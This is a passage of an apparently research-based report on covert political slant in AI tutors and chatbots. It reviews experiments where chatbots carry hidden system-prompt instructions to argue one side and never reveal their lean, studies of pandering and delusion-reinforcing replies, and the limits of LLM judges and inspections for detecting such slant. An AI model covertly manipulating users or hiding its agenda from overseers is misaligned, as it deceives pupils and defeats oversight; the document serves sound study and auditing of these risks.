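The same group measured how much people learned from the summaries. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the same two events and four versions, apparently on the same participants, who answered three factual questions about each event. Readers of the default AI summaries did better than readers of Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48). A smaller experiment with 193 people, which compared a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike with an expert-written blog post, gave the same figure.

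The smaller experiment gave the AI an advantage, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers before it wrote the summary. In the larger experiment, they drew the questions from facts that appeared in all four versions. The AI's sentences tended to be shorter and easier to read than Wikipedia's, which may explain the better recall.

Readers of the slanted summaries also remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version remembered slightly more than readers of the other two AI versions. A school that judged an AI tutor by a factual quiz could therefore see scores rise while the tutor biased its pupils' opinions.

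Karell and colleagues also told half of the participants whether an AI or a person had written the text. The AI summaries improved recall with or without this label. This finding is about memory for facts and does not show whether a label makes readers more resistant to a slant.

### Slanted suggestions while people write

Many pupils use AI to help them write as well as to look things up. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side suggested how to continue their sentences. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.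 *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026.

In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, roughly five times the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries. It also reports that people's attitudes moved even when they did not accept the suggested text, so copying the assistant's words cannot fully explain the shift. Perhaps a mid-sentence suggestion interrupts the writer's thinking before it has settled.

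Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence on them. Dolan (2026) reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that most people called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers also tried warning people about possible bias, before or after they wrote, but neither warning meaningfully reduced the shift in their views.

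### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure everyone encountered the slant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would know it well and might trust it.

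The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction in its system prompt to argue against the user's existing position on universal basic income, which is regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. The model was to add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when a related topic, such as jobs or taxes, had already come up. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these groups, of 632 people, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

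The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 (0.49 points) for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as an imaginary vote on payments of $1,500 a month. The covert argument moved about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21. The margin of error on the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote could be zero.

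Conversations seldom gave the covert chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

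This was a hidden agenda in nearly every sense, but the researchers told participants beforehand that they might see persuasive information, which could have made some of them wary.

### Why the results differ

The main results look inconsistent when set side by side. The questions differed between studies, so only the larger gaps mean much.

| Experiment | What people encountered | When researchers asked | Shift on a five-point scale |
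|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default | Short history summaries | Straight after reading | 0.10 |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal | Short history summaries | Straight after reading | 0.21 |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggestions while writing | After the writing task | About 0.5 |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Brief remarks in other conversations | At the end of eight weeks | 0.05 |
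| Velez and colleagues, open | One persuasive conversation | Straight after talking | 0.49 |

Some of the gap arises because the covert argument did not reach everyone. Velez and colleagues estimated its effect on the people who encountered it. The secret instruction raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points, so they divided the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 and got about 0.07. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone else. The result is twice the average effect but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

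More exposure did not seem to increase the effect on opinions either. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both groups had few such conversations, though (1.87 per person against 0.78), so this is weak evidence about a tutor that returns to a subject every week.

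The timing of the survey probably matters too. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, it fell to 0.059. An effect that fades within days would produce this pattern. But the researchers thought of this comparison afterwards, and people's own behaviour determined who was in each group, so it is suggestive at best.

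A July 2026 pilot by the same researchers is better evidence that the effect fades. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had one of two secret instructions. One was to give a balanced account of social media and mental health. The other was to make the case for the benefits, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, steer its web searches towards favourable research, and never reveal its lean. While the instructions were in place, people who used the one-sided version were more favourable to social media than those who used the balanced one, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero.

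Some shifts in belief lasted longer than others. The one-sided chatbot hardly changed whether people thought social media helps them stay connected to friends and family. But it made them less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful to mental health, and that effect was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks after the pilot. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found that the effects of personalised conversations with AI lasted up to 21 days, mostly by making people less confident in views they already held. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the reading, so the shifts they measured may have faded as well.

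Message strength is another likely explanation. In the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. A history summary is also about its subject throughout, whereas the covert chatbot inserted a remark into a conversation about something else. In a separate test with 1,000 people, the same two models moved opinion on basic income more, by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, in a single open conversation. But nobody in the main experiment received a longer covert message, so the experiment did not test message strength on its own.

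The effect of prior opinions is harder to assess. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Karell as saying that a famous event such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no shift, because many people already hold strong views about it. Karell's group has not tested this. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the strength of people's earlier opinions on basic income changed the covert effect. They had chosen a subject on which they expected opinions to be easy to move, so a lack of firm opinions can't by itself explain why the history summaries moved opinions more.

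Shu and colleagues probably measured the immediate effect of a text that people had been asked to read, while Velez and colleagues probably measured the effect that remained after a few passing remarks. Neither experiment resembles a year of slanted lessons. Karell suggests in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects "could compound" for frequent users. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear build-up, but most participants had encountered very little slanted content.

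The same gap between reaching people and persuading them appears in research on open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems now out-argue champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world. That is a fair challenge to fears of a superhuman propagandist, but it is less reassuring about slanted reference answers, because a slight change in how a generation remembers a strike, for example, would be very hard to trace to a chatbot.

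### Why one reader cannot see the pattern

Users of the covert chatbot agreed slightly more than other users that their chatbot felt biased (by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it any less during the experiment. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this might lose customers.

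But those differences emerged only when the researchers averaged the ratings of about 2,000 people and compared them with ratings of a chatbot that had no agenda. An individual user has no such comparison. The covert chatbot also contradicted its users' views, which gave them a reason to object. A slant that agrees with a reader's existing opinion is probably harder to notice, because the answer looks correct to them. And pupils cannot easily switch to another tutor if their school chose the one they use.

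A single answer, or even one matched pair of answers, is weak evidence that a tutor is slanted. Suppose a slanted tutor treats one party worse than its rival in 70% of matched pairs, while a fair tutor does so in 50%. If a pupil who thinks the two kinds of tutor equally likely sees one pair in which that party comes off worse, the probability that the tutor is slanted rises only from 50% to 58% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58). If the party came off worse in 70 of 100 independent pairs, the odds of a slant would be more than 3,000 to 1.

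Even this gives the pupil an unrealistic advantage, because a pupil does not normally see the matching answer. A pupil who did compare two answers might reasonably attribute the difference to chance or to the wording of the questions.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader would already need to know what was left out. A historian would see that the slanted account of the Ellery strike leaves out who killed the two dockers, but a 14-year-old who asked what happened would have no way to tell. The reader could check another source, but an answer that is clear and looks complete gives little reason to do so.

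Knowing the facts may not be enough protection either. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026) reports an experiment in which people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. People who read a summary containing misleading information remembered the event much less accurately than those who read a correct one. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 84% to 45%. In a separate analysis of the models' output, most of the AI summaries left out the most central event of the video they described.

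That experiment tested false information, and a slanted selection of true statements might distort memory less. But the participants had seen the event themselves, whereas most pupils can compare a tutor's account of a historical event only with what they have read or heard elsewhere.

How trustworthy a chatbot seems may be a poor guide to whether its answers are accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. On average, people who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

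In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But the slanted account of the Ellery strike would already comply with that instruction.

People may also be less guarded with an AI than with a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated small matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing back is one way a reader might discover that an answer is weak, and a pupil may do less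 of it with an AI tutor than with a classmate.

### Whether a warning helps

The writing-assistant experiments suggest that telling pupils their AI tutor may be biased would achieve little. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political* describes another study, in which Democrats and Republicans divided up a budget after talking to a slanted chatbot. Both groups moved towards the chatbot's politics, even when it opposed their own party. About half of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, but recognising it did not cancel its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

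Other research is more encouraging. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they regard the model as politically biased. Participants who received the stronger version of the treatment rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. They also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly.

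These findings may be compatible. The warning "This AI may be biased" applies to every answer and doesn't indicate which way to correct. Readers who are warned that the model leans towards a particular party know what to resist, especially if they support the other one. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of warning directly, so this explanation is a guess. Somebody would also have to measure the slant before a specific warning could be given. A pupil who learns to distrust all of a tutor's political claims will also discount its accurate corrections.

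### From adult readers to schoolchildren

Karell and colleagues recruited people aged 18 or over, and Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters, so their results are only an indirect guide to children. Research on AI in schools has tended to study pupils' performance rather than whether they absorb a tutor's slant. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Stanford SCALE's review of that research, reports among its key findings for students that AI tools improve work on maths, programming and writing while pupils have access to them, but that results are mixed once pupils work alone.

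The effect may well be larger in a classroom. Children have had less time to form opinions about history or politics, and they may assume that a school has checked what it gives them. More importantly, the covert chatbot's influence was limited because adults rarely talked to it about basic income, whereas if a history course includes a strike, every pupil will ask the tutor about it, read the answer closely and perhaps revise it for an exam. The social media pilot, in which the researchers assigned the topic, is therefore a better guide to a lesson than the eight-week experiment.

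Classrooms also offer some protection. A teacher or a textbook may supply what the tutor left out, and corrections can work, at least for adults who have just heard a conspiracy theory. The pilot's effect had nearly vanished after nine weeks, but the researchers had switched the instruction off by then, whereas a tutor with the same slant could return to related subjects year after year. An experiment to measure that would have to follow pupils for at least a school year and give some of them a tutor known to be slanted, which few parents or ethics committees would accept. A more acceptable design would give pupils different tutors already in use, measure each tutor's slant separately, and compare what the pupils came to believe.

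## Why schools and public bodies miss the pattern

An AI tutor is harder to check for slant than a new history textbook, though parents may expect a school to check both in the same way. Schools took a long time to find slant even in printed textbooks, although every pupil in a class had the same text, it stayed the same all year, and anyone with a copy could point to the page they objected to. A chat tutor writes a new answer for each pupil, and its answers can change whenever the supplier updates the software.

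### Textbooks that went unchecked

In 1949, the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, published a review of how American teaching materials described minority groups. Its ten-person staff had spent four years on 315 textbooks and related materials, according to Marcus's *The treatment of minorities in secondary school textbooks* (1961). The review found that about three-quarters of the space history books gave to Jews covered events before the first century AD, according to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the time, *Survey of school texts reveals perpetuation of group tensions curriculum changes urged*. It also found that some books described immigrants as arriving in "hordes" and "swarms".

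The Council concluded that textbooks were "not guilty of planned derogation of groups". It had found what this report calls latent bias. Much of the harm came from omission, as in the slanted lesson on the Ellery dock strike. A pupil who read several accurate pages about the ancient Hebrews and almost nothing about later Jews could conclude that Jews belonged to a vanished civilisation.

Before the Council's study, a panel under the anthropologist Franz Boas had found that 66% of 166 textbooks misused the concept of race, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *22% of science textbooks here seen teaching race doctrine akin to Nazis* reported. Publishing the findings did not fix the books quickly. Marcus worked for the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, and studied 48 of the most widely used secondary school textbooks in 1960. He saw "marked, if uneven improvement" overall,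 but four of the Council's five main criticisms about the treatment of Jews still applied to many of the books.

Marcus could prove his case by quoting the passages in which four textbooks blamed Jews or their leaders for the Crucifixion, and no publisher could deny having printed them. A parent who complains about an AI tutor may have only a screenshot, and the same question may produce a different answer the next day. When the *Washington Post* found one-sided answers in its 2026 test, OpenAI and Google replied that they could not reproduce them. Bogler (2026) points out in *The hardest bias to spot is your own*, from a newsletter for teachers, that a committee eventually checked the old textbooks, whereas the only person who checks an AI answer is its reader, usually a student on a phone at home.

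An AI tutor is quicker to inspect than a textbook. The Council's staff spent four years reading, but a computer can put thousands of questions to a chatbot in a day. It is hard to know, however, whether pupils would get the same answers as the tester.

### The same questions in 160 accounts

The Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory shows that the answer to a political question can depend on whose account is used to ask it. The Center for Information Technology Policy ran its questions through 160 users' accounts. One question asked where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, and another asked how someone who cared most about the cost of living should vote in Texas.

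ChatGPT's answers vary even when its settings stay the same, so the researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. With one answer per setting, they could have mistaken this variation for an effect of memory. They measured how much two memory-off answers differed from each other, and how much a memory-on answer differed from a memory-off one. The second difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale.

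Users would have struggled to notice the shift of 0.10 standard deviations towards their own party, because ChatGPT almost never told them outright how to vote. In an early version of the analysis, the Center for Information Technology Policy also reported that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

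The effect is small, and the researchers warn that their preliminary numbers may change. The participants were adults with their own ChatGPT accounts. A new school account would have less stored information about its user, although a tutor that adapts to each pupil over several years could collect a great deal.

Even a small effect of this kind is a problem for inspectors, because an official who opens a new account to try out a tutor will not see it. Nor would it help much to read a few pupils' conversations. Suppose an inspector compares answers given to two separate groups of pupils. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the inspector needs about this many independent answers from each group:

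*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

For *d* = 0.10, *n* is about 1,570. The Princeton researchers needed fewer people because they compared answers within the same account, which an inspector working from old conversations cannot do.

A chatbot may adapt to a user even without memory. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still tailored their answers to it. An inspector who asks one neutral question in a fresh conversation would miss this too.

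### Testing the model instead of the product

Most researchers test chatbots through an application programming interface (API) rather than the product that people use. An API lets software send requests directly to a model. This is cheaper and faster than typing questions into a website, but it can bypass the product's system prompt, filters and memory.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for conversations with vulnerable users. A language model played a person drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania or psychosis. It held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the ordinary website, where research assistants copied every message by hand. The research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for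 helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

OpenAI says the two API models are the ones behind the website, but they behaved differently through the API and on the website. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. A tester who used only the API would have judged the older model too harshly and the newer one too leniently, and could not have corrected both results with the same adjustment.

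This was a small study of models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the human graders agreed with each other only moderately. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison from March to May 2026, reported in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, putting each question through the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and they were more consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

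Memory cannot explain that gap, because Wang and colleagues turned it off and opened a new browser profile for each trial. They also tried to imitate the products by adding system prompts that people had collected and published, and by changing the API's settings, but neither reliably closed the gap. Companies do not reveal exactly which model produces each answer on their websites, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

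Neither study measured political slant, but the *New York Times* test of Grok in 2025 suggests that slant can differ in the same way. A school that tested only the business version would have missed the public chatbot's shift to the right.

Tests of ChatGPT's website may also be a poor guide to a school tutor. Many suppliers build their products on a developer's API and add their own instructions, documents and filters. The developer's own test results would show little about the effects of those additions. The school needs results for the tutor itself, with the settings that its pupils use.

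Those results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with another project's results from August. The model had the same name both times, but in August it showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar margin. CyberScoop reports that between two rounds of a study, Google's AI stopped writing summaries in response to election questions in private browsing mode and gave only links. In both cases the product improved or became more cautious, but a supplier could make it worse just as quietly, and a school that had tested its AI tutor in August would be relying on results for an earlier version.

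### What schools check before they buy

England has some of the most detailed official guidance on AI products for schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, sets standards mainly for suppliers, but schools can also use them when deciding what to buy. The standards cover privacy, security, copyright, filtering of harmful content, mental health and several aspects of how a product should teach. None addresses whether a tutor treats political parties alike or gives a fair account of history.

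The slanted Ellery lesson, which hid who killed the two dockers, would have little trouble meeting most of these standards.

| Part of the guidance | What it expects | Why it could miss the Ellery lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful or inappropriate content | The lesson contains nothing that a filter would normally block |
| Monitoring | The product records prompts and answers and alerts staff to harmful content | It would record the lesson without raising an alert |
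| Security | The product prevents unauthorised modifications | The supplier or ministry may have authorised the slanted instruction |
| Design and testing | The product consistently performs as intended | A hidden agenda may be part of what the operator intended |
| Governance | The supplier assesses risks and accepts complaints | A pupil who doesn't notice the omission won't complain |
| Manipulation | The product does not flatter, pressure or mislead users | The rule against misleading users might apply, but nobody has to compare answers |

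The rule on manipulation comes closest. *Generative AI* says that products should not deceive or mislead users or express unjustified confidence. An inspector could argue that the Ellery lesson misleads by omission, but would first have to know about the missing facts. The guidance also mentions bias, but in connection with equality law and discrimination, which is a different problem from a one-sided account of a strike.

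Suppliers may not meet even the existing standards. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, calls the January additions significant and suspects that many tools already in schools don't meet them. A school with limited time will probably start with risks such as self-harm and data leaks, which seems reasonable.

Most US school districts check a product's privacy protections before they buy it, according to Knox (2026) in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*. Knox, who has worked at the US Department of Education, proposes that districts also test for bias. An evaluator would submit nearly identical pieces of work under different names and check whose history the tool "tells in full". The history check would cover much of what the English guidance leaves out.

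Oklahoma goes further than most states and requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. A teacher could review a worksheet this way, but probably not a live tutor's answers, which are written a few seconds before the pupil reads them. Even with worksheets, a teacher reviewing them one at a time might approve 50 in a row that each left out a different fact unfavourable to the same side.

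### What tests of tutoring measure

A school might also look at how well a tutor teaches. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In its example, a pupil solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2. A good tutor asks the pupil to try 2 in the equation, while a bad one replies that *x* is 5 and shows all the working. The bad tutor's reply is correct but leaves the pupil nothing to do.

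The benchmark sorts possible harms into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks, including historical distortion and "biased or one-sided claims". But the researchers started from existing sets of maths and science problems, so they couldn't test for either risk on topics such as wars, elections or strikes. Schools can therefore learn very little from a tutor's score about how it would describe a colonial war.

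Some of the results are still relevant to slant. One category covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment. In this category, the 11 models gave harmful answers an average of 17.7% of the time to single questions and 77.8% of the time in longer conversations. The researchers wrote the longer conversations to have the pupil gradually push the tutor towards a particular fault, so these figures do not show how often such faults occur in ordinary lessons. But they suggest that a tutor can pass a test of single questions and still encourage a pupil to stop checking what it says.

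Good teaching technique can make a slant harder to find. Under the English guidance, a tutor should give hints and ask questions before explaining anything. A tutor with the slanted instruction about strikes could follow this advice by asking, "How do you think families in Ellery felt when bread went up by a third?" and then, "What could the dockers have done instead of stopping work?" These are reasonable questions, and a reviewer might praise them for making the pupil think. But they lead the pupil towards the same view as the slanted paragraph, and they contain no statement for a fact-checker to examine. The pupil may also hold that view more firmly after seeming to reach it alone.

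### Who could see the pattern, and why they might not look

Finding a slant in everyday use requires comparing many answers to many pupils, which a teacher is badly placed to do. Suppose 30 pupils each ask an AI history tutor two questions a week for 36 weeks. The tutor will write 2,160 answers, and a teacher who reads one in 20 will see 108 of them, spread over a year's worth of topics. A strong slant could be detected with fewer than 1,570 answers per group, but pupils seldom ask matching questions about both sides of a dispute, so the teacher would have few fair comparisons to make.

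The supplier usually holds the full record. Under the English guidance, a product should store pupils' prompts and its own answers, but the reports for teachers instead cover matters such as attempts to reach prohibited content, time spent on the tool and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. For personal and emotional exchanges, the reports should give a pupil's level of engagement but not what the pupil wrote. A supplier could search the records of hundreds of schools for one-sided answers about a political party or a war, but if no buyer asks it to, it has little to gain from a clean result and could lose contracts over a bad one.

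A ministry that buys for a whole country could demand the records, or at least a summary of them. It may not want to, especially if it supplied the slanted instruction or, as in El Salvador, helped to develop the tutor. Officials with no political interest in the result might still hesitate, because a bad finding would embarrass the people who chose the product.

Public scrutiny can also lead to distortion. Bogler writes that schools withdrew some textbooks that asked students to question American history. Opponents could attack those books because they could read them, just as Marcus could criticise the biased ones. A supplier that expects similar attacks might tell its tutor to avoid anything that could upset parents. That instruction might sound neutral, but in a town where the dockers' employer still owns the port, it could keep the wage cut out of the lesson as effectively as an order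 to protect the company.

Privacy rules make outside research harder still. Under the English guidance, suppliers should store as little personal information about pupils as possible, let only authorised staff see it, and use it only for monitoring and safeguarding. These protections are sensible, but a strict reading could stop a supplier from giving conversations to a researcher looking for political slant. The Princeton team dealt with a similar problem by letting participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, then running software to remove sensitive details. To do the same in schools, researchers would probably need consent from thousands of parents and help from the company whose product they wanted to test.

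## Testing a model from the outside

Outsiders who suspect a model is slanted usually have to test it without the developer's help. They can send it questions and read its answers, but they can't see its training data, system prompt or internal workings. Researchers call this a black-box test. Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so most testers would use an LLM judge. The judge can miss slanted answers or wrongly flag clean ones, and the wrong flags are the bigger problem when slanted answers are rare.

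### How often judges miss a slant

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured both kinds of error. They listed ten categories of "hidden intentions", including political manipulation, covert advertising, fake expertise and deliberate vagueness. The term includes behaviour that emerges from training without anyone intending it, so it covers latent biases as well as hidden agendas.

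The researchers created the slants themselves so that they could be sure which answers were slanted. They set up two small open models to misbehave on one topic and answer normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever the question was about cars, and another refused harmless questions about pizza. The researchers collected answers to 400 prompts in each category, 4,000 in all, and about half of the answers were slanted. Three people checked a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict matched the label at least 87.5% of the time in every category.

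Ten language models then judged the answers under two conditions. In one, they received a description of the specific manipulation to look for. In the other, they were asked only to spot manipulation in general, which is closer to the position of a school that doesn't know what a supplier might have hidden.

GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the slanted answers with the description and 20% without it. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, missed 22% with the description and 52% without it. Without a description, the newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more slanted ones (27%). Giving a judge all ten descriptions at once helped only partly, and o3 still missed a third of the slanted answers.

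The results behind these averages varied widely by category. Without a description, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the deliberately vague answers but only 1.5% of the politically manipulative ones. The political figure is less reassuring than it looks because the planted slants were extreme, with far-right views in answers about immigration and far-left views in answers about equality. The slanted lesson on the Ellery dock strike contained no such extreme views. A judge that rarely detects vagueness might well miss a tutor that describes one party's record in detail but is vague about the other's.

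Every slant in the test was overt and appeared within a single answer. Srivastav and colleagues point out that real cases should therefore be harder to detect.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Half of the answers in that test were slanted, but in ordinary use the share is probably much lower. This matters because a tester needs to know how many of the flagged answers really are slanted, a figure called precision:

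*Precision* = (*TPR* × *π*) ÷ (*TPR* × *π* + *FPR* × (1 − *π*))

Here *π* is the prevalence, the share of all answers that are slanted. *TPR* is the share of slanted answers that the judge flags, and *FPR* is the false-positive rate, the share of clean answers that the judge flags.

Suppose a tester gives 10,000 of a tutor's answers to GPT-4.1 without a description, and 1% of them are slanted. GPT-4.1 flags 80 of the 100 slanted answers, but it also wrongly flags 1,881 (19%) of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 1,961 flags are right, a precision of about 4%. Someone checking the flags by hand would have to read about 25 for every slanted answer found.

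The same calculation for other judges, using their average error rates, gives similarly poor results.

| Judge | Has a description? | Slanted answers missed | Clean answers flagged | True flags in 10,000 | False flags in 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 12% | 10% | 88 | 990 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20% | 19% | 80 | 1,881 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 18% | 11% | 82 | 1,089 | 7% |
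| GPT-5.4 | No | 27% | 10% | 73 | 990 | 7% |
| o3 | Yes | 22% | 10% | 78 | 990 | 7% |
| o3 | No | 52% | 3% | 48 | 297 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 7% | 15% | 93 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 2% | 66% | 98 | 6,534 | 1% |

Without a description, o3 has the best precision because it flags so few answers, but it misses more than half of the slanted ones. Claude Opus 4 finds nearly all of the slanted answers but also flags two-thirds of the clean ones.

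A tester who suspects a particular slant can do much better, at least when the slant is crude. Given a description of political manipulation, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean answers in that category, compared with about 25% without the description. If 1% of answers were manipulative, roughly half of its flags would be right with the description and 4% without it.

The tester can also make slanted answers more common in the sample by choosing the questions. A tutor with a secret instruction about strikes may give slanted answers in only a tiny share of its lessons, but in nearly all of those about strikes. Asking it about 200 different strikes would produce plenty of slanted answers, but the tester would first have to guess that strikes are the subject.

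### Comparing whole sets of answers

A judge that is nearly useless for picking out single answers can still help to show whether one tutor is more slanted than another. The tester gives both tutors the same questions, has the judge grade all the answers, and compares the share that it flags. That share is:

*Flag rate* = *FPR* + *π* × (*TPR* − *FPR*)

For a clean tutor, *π* is zero and GPT-4.1 without a description flags 19% of the answers. For a tutor with 1% prevalence, the flag rate is 0.19 + 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.19), or 19.61%. The false flags are still there, but they appear at nearly the same rate on both sides, so the comparison largely cancels them out. What remains is a difference of 0.61 percentage points, and the tester needs enough answers to distinguish it from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% significance level, the number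 of answers needed from each tutor is about:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With rates of 19% and 19.61%, *n* is roughly 66,000. A computer can collect that many answers, but they have to be reasonably independent, so asking the same 100 questions 660 times each would not work. The result would show that one tutor's answers get more flags, but not which answers are slanted or which side they favour.

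The number of answers needed falls quickly as slanted answers become more common. When 10% of a tutor's answers are slanted, the flag rate is 25.1%, and about 720 answers from each tutor are enough. The covert chatbot in the eight-week persuasion experiment raised basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations. If a judge did as well on whole conversations as GPT-4.1 did on single answers, a tester would need about 5,800 conversations each from that chatbot and a clean one. Velez and colleagues note that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the effort easier to detect. They suggest that outside auditors watch for chatbots that start giving more politicised answers to the same prompts.

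The best judge for finding individual slanted answers may not be the best for comparing sets of answers. Without a description, o3 misses more than half of the slanted answers, but it wrongly flags very few clean ones. So if 1% of answers were slanted, o3 would need only about 24,000 answers per tutor to compare sets, while GPT-4.1 would need 66,000.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can also turn the formula round and estimate how common slanted answers are:

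*π* = (*flag rate* − *FPR*) ÷ (*TPR* − *FPR*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines how LLM judges grade AI agents that handle transactions. It argues that testers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their results, not just report it alongside them.

This comparison assumes that the reference tutor has no slant and that the judge wrongly flags the same share of clean answers from both tutors. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose the tutor under test has no slant but writes longer and more cautious answers, and the judge wrongly flags 19.61% of them. The result would look exactly like a slant in 1% of answers, and collecting more answers would only make the tester more confident of a false conclusion. If the reference tutor has the same slant as the tutor under test, the comparison will not detect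 it.

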